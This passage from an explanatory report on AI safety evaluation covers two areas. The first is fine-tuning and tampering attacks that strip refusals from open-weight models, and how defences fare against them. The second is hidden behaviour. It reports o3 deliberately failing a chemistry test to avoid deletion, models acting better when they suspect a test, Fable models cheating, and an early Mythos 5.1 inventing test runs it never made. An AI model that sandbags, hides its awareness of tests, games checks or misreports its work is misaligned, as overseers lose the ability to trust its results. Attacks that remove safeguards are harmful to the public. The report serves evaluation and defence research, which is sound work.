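The attacks also tended to succeed on the same models. Each model had 11 results, one per attack. Using principal component analysis, the researchers could summarize these as three combined scores per model, which explained 89% of the variation. The attacks therefore probably exploit related weaknesses, which is why a model's result on one attack can provide information about its results on others.

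To test this, Che and colleagues used the results of some attacks to predict the worst that any prompt attack would do to a model. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose modestly, from *r* = 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to *r* = 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included (1 would be perfect). Adding tampering results didn't consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks did on average, so they are useful for estimating the worst case.

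### How far the pattern can be trusted

All 65 models descend from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and most are snapshots from eight training runs, so the result of 64 out of 65 is much weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. A different base model, or one a hundred times larger, might behave differently.

Even within this family, fine-tuning underestimated AISI's secret attack on five models, or one in 13. And on the original model, with nothing suppressed, the best prompt attack scored four points higher than the best tampering attack. Evaluators who want a cautious estimate should run both kinds of attack and report the higher score.

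The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using nine variants of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of them. It didn't reliably beat Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, though the two tended to succeed on the same models. This is a serious limitation, because real attackers can also use multiple turns.

Results from one test may not carry over to another. Che and colleagues tried to use tampering results from WMDP-Bio to predict scores on a separate AISI biology test, but results from most kinds of tampering were poor predictors. An evaluator who cares about virology or exploit-writing should tamper with the model and then test that skill, instead of relying on a general benchmark.

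Of the kinds of tampering tested, fine-tuning on biology text usually gave the highest score, so it suits a cautious estimate. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on ordinary text recovered less capability but better predicted which models would fail to resist prompts, including AISI's secret prompt. Evaluators who want to rank models by their resistance to prompts may learn more from these milder changes.

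### Searching for the strongest attack

A thief who fails to remove a model's refusals can adjust the training settings and try again. Many tests of defences don't account for this. According to *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that defence research often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers could confirm only several hundred.

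TamperBench is a set of software tools that makes such tests comparable. Hossain and colleagues used it to run nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five models with added defences. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers then picked the run that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

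This last condition keeps the results realistic. Without it, the search sometimes found models that complied with everything but had lost most of their abilities. One fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. Such a model would look dangerous if only compliance were measured, but it would be little help to an attacker.

All 21 models failed. Under its worst attack, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines willingness to answer with how specific and convincing the answer is. In smaller experiments, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored 0.88 and 0.93, so size didn't protect them.

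How well a defence appears to work can depend heavily on the strength of the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short attack that used few harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But when the researchers searched for the best full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every version of the experiment, with or without tuning.

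If a defence fails under one in ten combinations of settings, a tester who tries one combination at random has a 90% chance of declaring the defence sound. Trying 40 random combinations cuts the chance of missing the weakness to about 1.5% (0.9^40), and an automated search that learns from its earlier runs should do better. But choosing the highest of 40 scores favours lucky runs, so testers should check the top-scoring combination on questions that the search didn't use.

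An attacker may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks with no training succeeded 16% to 97% of the time against models built to resist fine-tuning, compared with less than 10% without an attack. Testers who try only fine-tuning could miss this weakness.

TamperBench mainly measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests after tampering. Its harmfulness score doesn't show whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, or whether it would help anyone make a weapon. To learn what a capable thief would gain, testers also have to train the model for the dangerous task and measure how well it performs.

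### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025 before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker: a technically skilled group with good training infrastructure, its own data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. The group couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training.

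The researchers first used reinforcement learning on the larger of the two gpt-oss models to bring its refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges with a terminal.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The biology comparison used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, while the hacking comparison used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

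| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the harmful training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others; similar on average on outside tests | Worse on every test where o3 scored above zero |
| Compared with open models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |

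None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which brief specialist training didn't fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either hacking or biology, and OpenAI then released the weights. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known threats.

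The comparison with open models was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little risk. The conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of "High" is less secure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that restoring biology documents filtered out of the original training data might have produced a stronger model.

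They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new open model is slightly better than the last, each can pass such a test even as their combined gains reach a dangerous level. Open models have since become much better at hacking, so the 2025 verdict on gpt-oss cannot be used to judge GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

The method has held up better than the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. It also asks developers to consider other changes, such as merging the model with another or compressing it. Current safeguards typically fail under these changes.

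### Removing the knowledge before training

Most of these defences are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. Developers can instead remove the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learns it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

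Computing power wouldn't stop an attacker from going that far. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $170 at $5 per chip-hour, the price used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder to obtain. Making the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

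Filtering also has a weakness that fine-tuning tests don't reveal. The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, as it might if the model had a search tool. Adding another defence helped, but nothing withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. Filtering seems to work much better for specialist knowledge than for general behaviour, such as a tendency to write abusive text.

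*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the main result. The same model can be written with different weights, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, and some versions are quicker to retrain than others. The researchers rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models with little computation and without changing the models' answers. After 293 training steps, the rewritten filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the original filtered model. Rewriting the unfiltered model in a different way made it slower to retrain than the original filtered model.

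Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written, but their figures support a weaker claim. On questions that the models hadn't trained on, the filtered model scored 45% before its weights were rewritten and 54% after, while the unfiltered model scored 60%. The gap shrank from 15 points to 6, and with only three runs of each, the remaining 6 could be chance. The main comparison also speeds up only the filtered model, whereas an attacker would choose the fastest version of either. And 293 steps is a much shorter test than 10,000. The paper does establish that slow recovery under one attack isn't enough to certify a model as resistant, even if the model never trained on the dangerous data.

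In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a newer method that adds active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, every 50 steps during training, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on all the text.

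| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression during training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. Two million tokens is only about twenty novels' worth of text. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The token counts aren't comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone looks much stronger, because the experiments used different subjects and measures of recovery.

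In the study of protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text, fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance, though this took more resources for larger models. Filtering data before training remains the best-supported way to make knowledge harder to restore. But nobody can yet predict how long it would delay an attacker who has a frontier model, and the delay may be short if the missing data are easy to get.

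### Who runs the test, and with what budget

The developer usually has to do the training before a release, since it holds the weights and has the best tools. It also has a reason to stop too early, because a weak attack makes the model look safer. Outsiders can reduce this problem by setting the budget and passing score in advance and withholding the final test questions from the developer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI did the training and worked with the non-profit SecureBio on some of the biology tests. Whoever trains the dangerous version also has to protect it at least as well as the original, and OpenAI didn't release the versions it trained.

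A test meant to estimate what prompts could recover should use only a little training, because long training can teach the model things it never knew. A test meant to estimate what a thief could do with the weights should allow such teaching. The training budgets below are suggestions based on the published experiments.

| What the test represents | Training to allow | Closest published example |
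|---|---|---|
| Prompts that nobody has found | A few dozen steps at most | Che and colleagues |
| A hobbyist with a downloaded model | Removal of refusals, with a search over settings | Hossain and colleagues |
| A criminal group with tens of thousands of dollars | Thousands of steps on the best data it could obtain, then tests with search tools | O'Brien and colleagues |
| A well-funded group or a state | Reinforcement learning with expert-made data and at least a seven-figure computing budget | Wallace and colleagues |

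The group with $20,000 in the earlier threat model could repeat the fine-tuning from *Deep Ignorance* more than 100 times at $170 each. Fine-tuning a frontier model would cost far more per run, so testers should work out the budget for the size of model they are testing. They should also record scores throughout training and report whether the scores were still rising when the money ran out.

A comparison model helps testers tell whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge the target already had or taught it something new. Suppose testers use the same examples to fine-tune the target and a similar model that never saw the dangerous material. If the target reaches 65% after 20 steps and the comparison model reaches 30%, the target almost certainly had the knowledge already. If both reach 65%, the examples probably taught it to them.

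### When every model fails

If all 21 models fail a test, a pass-or-fail result doesn't help anyone choose between them. Testers can instead report how much an attacker must spend to bring a model to a given level of skill. A model that takes $50,000 of expert data to alter is safer against hobbyists than one that takes an afternoon on a rented computer, though a state could defeat both.

A developer planning an open release should assume that refusals will disappear and ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, basing its argument for release on the model's limited capability. If the fine-tuned model is too capable, more refusal training won't solve the problem. The developer could filter the data and train again, keep the weights closed, or delay the release until other open models have the same skills. Delaying is the weakest option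 because it leads to the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

### Whether the test is too harsh for a hosted model

One could object that these tests are irrelevant to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Customers can't edit its weights, except in limited ways where the developer sells fine-tuning, and they also face filters and bans. On this view, the fine-tuned score would overstate the hosted product's risk.

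The objection is right about customers. Against representation rerouting, the best prompt attack succeeded 28% of the time and fine-tuning succeeded 66% of the time. Nobody knows whether a better prompt would come close to 66%, so that figure would be a poor forecast of what customers will achieve. A developer shouldn't have to withdraw a hosted model merely because fine-tuning defeats its refusals, since this seems to be true of nearly every model.

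A failed tampering test should affect how far anyone trusts even the hosted product, because it means the dangerous ability is present. Only refusal training, filters, account controls and the security of the weights prevent its misuse. The developer can't argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. If the weights leak, attackers can alter them too, and the test then reflects what they could realistically do.

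A model that withstands a wide range of tampering gives much stronger reassurance. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard such resistance as strong evidence that a model lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour, so even a successful jailbreak would elicit little of it. Evaluators can therefore ask for a tampering test of a hosted model without making it a condition of release. If the model fails, they should examine its other protections more closely.

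## Testing for behaviour that outputs may hide

A model's answers can mislead evaluators even when no outside attacker is involved. If the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately hold back an ability it has (sandbagging). Sending more queries may not help, because the model may recognise those as tests too.

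*Evaluation Awareness*, by Joe O'Brien, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models faced deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

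Recognising a test can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the test's answers. Sometimes recognition seems to change nothing, as when GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested in Apollo's evaluation but still answered correctly. Evaluators therefore need to know whether a model suspects a test and how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

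### Looking behind an answer

| Evidence | What the testers do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Compare the model's answers to different versions of a test | Queries |
| Raw reasoning | Read what the model writes while working towards an answer, and look for mentions of a test | The full reasoning text |
| Edited reasoning | Delete or insert a thought such as "this is probably a test", then let the model continue | Permission to write part of the model's reasoning |
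| Activation readings | Look for signs of the same thought in the activations, whether or not the model writes it down | Activations |
| Steering | Change the activations to weaken or strengthen the thought, and see whether the behaviour changes | Permission to alter activations while the model runs |

Reading a model's reasoning or activations can show that a thought accompanies a behaviour. To learn whether the thought affects the behaviour, testers have to change the thought by editing the reasoning or steering the activations.

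To steer a model, testers find a direction, or vector, as they would a refusal direction, but they compare prompts that describe a test with similar prompts that don't. They can add the vector to the model's activations, subtract it, or use it as a probe to measure how strongly the activations already point that way.

### Editing the reasoning

Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to learn whether awareness of being tested affected how often it took covert actions, meaning actions it concealed. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

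Both changes suggest that o3 behaved better when it suspected a test. The two comparisons are separate because their starting rates differ. In the comparison that removed the remarks, an evaluator who ignored o3's awareness of being tested would have reported little more than half the rate that o3 showed without them.

The method doesn't always work. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes a similar attempt on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The result couldn't be interpreted because the idea of a test came up again later in the model's reasoning. Outsiders also can't usually edit a closed model's reasoning. Since Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users write the start of a reply for its models to finish.

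### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Editing can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down. O'Brien reports that when AISI tested Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. These figures don't prove that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything, since a model may be able to recognise a test without having considered whether it is in one.

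The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic checked whether the model was aware of being tested without saying so. Anthropic ran automated audits, in which one model puts another through invented scenarios, and discarded any that mentioned tests or monitoring. In the rest, it used a tool to describe Mythos Preview's activations in ordinary words at the point in each turn where the model was about to reply. Another model judged whether the descriptions suggested awareness of a test.

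In the audits, the model showed no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs of it in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. The awareness was only unspoken in 6.5% of turns and only spoken in 0.8%, which leaves 0.3% with both. In one scenario, a user of a darknet marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a safety evaluation.

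As a control, Anthropic applied the same tool to about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its staff. The tool found unspoken awareness in only seven turns, or 0.3%, so it doesn't report awareness everywhere. But coding has much lower stakes than a uranium purchase, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings might be more common in real high-stakes situations. A separate probe for awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

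### How far to trust the readings

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers build the tool by training two models together. One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activation, but nothing directly rewards the text for being true. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but often get details wrong, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in the original passage.

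Nobody can check a reading against what a model actually believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the situation in three ways and checked whether the readings from Opus 4.6 changed as expected:

- They compared tests with real use, and found more awareness in the tests.
- They steered the model towards or away from awareness, and the readings moved the same way.
- They made test prompts more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests they rewrote.

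On 10 of 16 evaluations, the readings flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. The researchers took readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any reading suggested awareness. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of suggesting awareness, this rule would flag about 40% of transcripts, while checking only ten tokens would flag about 10%. The rule can also miss awareness. In a blackmail scenario, the readings flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the model's own words did, because the random tokens often missed the short passage in which the model mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

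The same problem affects comparisons between models. Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness in 6.5% of turns, but in more than a quarter of conversations. The figures for newer models are higher, but they measure the share of audit transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness. A score of 6 means that the readings connected the awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives rates of 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The rise from 32% to 43% may be meaningful, but these rates can't be meaningfully compared with the 6.5% of turns for Mythos Preview.

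cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair. A model that notices every test and always behaves the same way is easier to evaluate than one that notices a few tests and changes its behaviour in them. Anthropic had already listed the possibility that awareness is more common than it believes among the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

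### Measuring the effect on behaviour

Anthropic measured this effect in an early version of Mythos Preview. It built one vector for recognising a test, another for sensitivity to monitoring, and a third for behaving differently under observation. It then repeated the audits while subtracting each vector. As a control, it steered with vectors made from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

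Subtracting the awareness vectors made Mythos Preview mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The ordinary audits probably made the model look a little safer than it is, but steering did not reveal drastically different behaviour.

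Evaluators can learn something about the effect of awareness from queries alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also tests only the effect of increasing awareness. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the original runs, so 34% may understate how often it cheats when it suspects nothing.

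An evaluator could try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested by telling it that it isn't. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested this on a model trained to produce a particular marker when it saw signs of an evaluation. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's rate almost to zero, and prompts generally worked better than steering. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A frontier model might not believe either statement, since a tester could easily write both.

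### Hunting for a hidden ability

Evaluators can test their methods on models deliberately trained to hide something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes one such test at AISI. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

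The blue team had the weights throughout, but the rules limited how it could use them. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct examples. To succeed, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was.

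| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Left its abilities intact but made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Left its abilities intact but made it switch languages | 91% | 49% |
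| Yew | Padded a small model to make it look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly before fine-tuning and two after it. At first, it was confident that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model anyone should deploy. It correctly suspected Oak, but most strongly on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging.

Transcripts did little to reveal sandbagging because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy a real weaker model, so their errors looked like genuine mistakes. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

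Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but examples from other tests didn't work. The blue team caught Cedar with fine-tuning but ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, where it would probably have exposed Oak. Fine-tuning also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

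Evaluators testing capabilities may not need to know why a model underperformed if they can restore its full performance and see what it can do. They also don't need to see activations, because a developer could let them fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. But a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that holds back for its own reasons. Both sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part.

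Anthropic used the weaker method, reading transcripts, to look for sandbagging in Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 reports that a model graded 500 transcripts from biological and chemical weapons tests and 300 from hacking tests, and scored none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is some reassurance, because nobody had trained Mythos 5.1 to imitate a weaker model, and sandbagging might be easier to detect in a model without that training. But Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at following instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

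### Hunting for a planted goal

Activation readings did better in a search for a hidden goal. For a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting biases it had learned about, not just that it tended to add chocolate to recipes.

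Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents with different sets of tools:

- Agents that could question the model and read descriptions of its activations were able to find the goal without its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a fixed set of features, did not reliably help with any set of tools.
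- When agents could search only the early training documents, where the fictional study appeared, the search alone worked well and the activation readings added nothing.

The readings also didn't help agents find many more of the individual biases. They mainly helped connect the odd behaviours to a common cause.

This result warrants caution. The method's inventors ran the comparison, and they changed an existing grading scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. Readings from a later layer also missed the general goal, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to use could easily have missed it too. An outsider with only query access couldn't build the tool, because it starts as a copy of the target model.

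### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need white-box access to test for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. A model that is willing to deceive people and can recognise tests could behave perfectly in every query-only test and then misbehave after release, so evaluators should expect such a model to have a perfect record.

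Reading a model's reasoning reveals whether it suspects it is being tested only if it writes that suspicion down, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to conceal such suspicions better. Safety training could make this worse by teaching a model to stop expressing a bad goal without removing the goal. Apollo considers activations harder to disguise than outputs. It concludes that evaluators must assume the model is always aware of being tested and that this awareness significantly affects every result they get from queries alone.

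Apollo asks developers for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its own models in safety tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. More generally, it thinks they should get the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Apollo's argument for equal access is strong, although Apollo tests models for AI companies and would benefit from that access. The argument does not depend on the tools being perfect. Anthropic reported that steering had only modest effects on Mythos Preview, but an evaluator who can't steer the model cannot repeat the experiment, try other vectors or check whether Anthropic missed something. Apollo notes that the EU's Code of Practice already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for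 a developer's own evaluators.

Awareness of the benchmark does not always affect the results. Telling Fable 5.1 about the benchmark barely changed its behaviour, while the same statement had a large effect on Fable 5.2. Evaluators should measure the effect in each model.

Apollo may also be too optimistic about how hard activations are to disguise. Taylor and colleagues didn't let their red team train models against the probes, and noted that earlier research had shown such training could help models evade probes. Even without this training, the double negatives caused false alarms.

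### What steering and readings can get wrong

Steering can damage a model as well as change its beliefs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites studies in which steering made text less coherent or reduced other abilities. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some steering strengths. When the same model was steered towards evaluation awareness in another experiment, it occasionally claimed that its task was to administer an evaluation.

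Testers can avoid most of this by steering gently, but the model may then remain somewhat suspicious. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview at about the highest strength that didn't produce strange outputs. If the model still suspected a test at that strength, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of awareness.

It could also have overestimated the effect. The activations that represent "this may be a test" might overlap with those that represent "this person may be trying to trick me". Subtracting the first would then make the model more trusting in general, and it might cooperate with misuse that it would refuse in real life. The largest increase Anthropic saw was in misuse. Its control vectors help rule out that any change to the activations would have had this effect, but they can't rule out an overlap between the two kinds of suspicion.

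A sign that a model recognises a test does not show whether it is planning to deceive the testers or trying to please them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering gpt-oss-20b with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both kinds of steering raised the model's evaluation awareness by similar amounts.

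A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. In some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the readings suggested that the model believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In others it seemed to recognise a test but never mentioned it, and it behaved well. Anthropic didn't consider either pattern a sign of significant misalignment.

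Activation readings are most useful as leads that evaluators can check in another way. In one session, the early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one had won decisively in its test runs. The readings suggested that the model had invented the runs. The transcript confirmed this by showing that the model had no tools for running code.

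## Giving evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights

Outside evaluators can't read a closed model's activations, compute its gradients or fine-tune it without the developer's help. Developers reasonably object that each extra kind of access could let someone copy the model or get past its safeguards. An evaluator might misuse the access, or a thief might break into the evaluator's systems.

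Several arrangements let evaluators study a model's internals while the developer keeps the weights. They differ in how much data leaves the developer's control and in how much the evaluators have to take on trust.

### What richer access can give away

An attacker can use even a model's ordinary answers to train a copy of it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who partly reconstructed GPT-2's training data and, in a separate study, stole part of a language model in commercial use.

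Richer outputs make it easier to work out the weights, especially in combination. In the toy model that chose between "hot", "cold" and "blue", activations of 2 and 1 gave "hot" a score of 2.5. Suppose a second prompt produces activations of 1 and 1 and a score of 1.5. Only the first activation changed, and both it and the score fell by 1, so the first weight for "hot" must be 1, which leaves 0.5 for the second. Gradients can be even more direct. The gradient of the score for "hot" with respect to the two activations is (1, 0.5), which is the two weights.

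A real model has many layers, so a few readings reveal far less about it than about the toy model. But the toy model shows why a developer might agree to release either the last layer's activations or the raw scores for each word, but not both.

### RUSI's ratings

In a May 2026 report published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a UK defence and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. A dash means they considered the pairing not applicable.

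| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreaks | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
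| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. Weaponisation means using the model to do real harm, and lingering access means access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

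In the report's severity ratings, "high" means that the access is a main route to the failure, which would be much harder without it. The ratings don't measure how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do. Queries get a high rating for jailbreaks almost by definition, but every customer can query a released model, so an evaluator who does the same adds little risk.

The matrix's row for reading internals covers activations, architecture and weights. Its high rating for theft rests largely on the possibility of copying the weights directly, which an evaluator who receives only activations can't do. Hurel and colleagues cite no case of anyone reconstructing a model from its activations. A developer therefore can't use the matrix to judge how dangerous it would be to release only activations, as Apollo and others are asking.

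Permission to change a model's internals receives the largest number of high risk ratings, partly because an attacker could plant a backdoor. A developer can avoid most of that danger by letting evaluators alter a separate copy and deleting it afterwards, so no change reaches customers. The copy could still be dangerous while it exists, since it may no longer refuse any request.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and some individual consultations. Participants and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in how much access outsiders get, although the report argues for more outside evaluation.

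The report describes its ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. A developer could reasonably use the matrix as a checklist of threats to protect against, but not as evidence that a particular request is too dangerous.

### Analysis as a service

The simplest arrangement extends the ordinary API. Evaluators send prompts and specify which activations or gradients they want, and the developer's computers run the model and return them. For fine-tuning, the evaluators upload training examples, the developer trains a copy, and the evaluators query that copy without receiving its weights.

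The service could also offer the steered models that Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have. But if the developer chooses the steering vector and keeps it secret, the evaluators can't check that it does what the developer claims.

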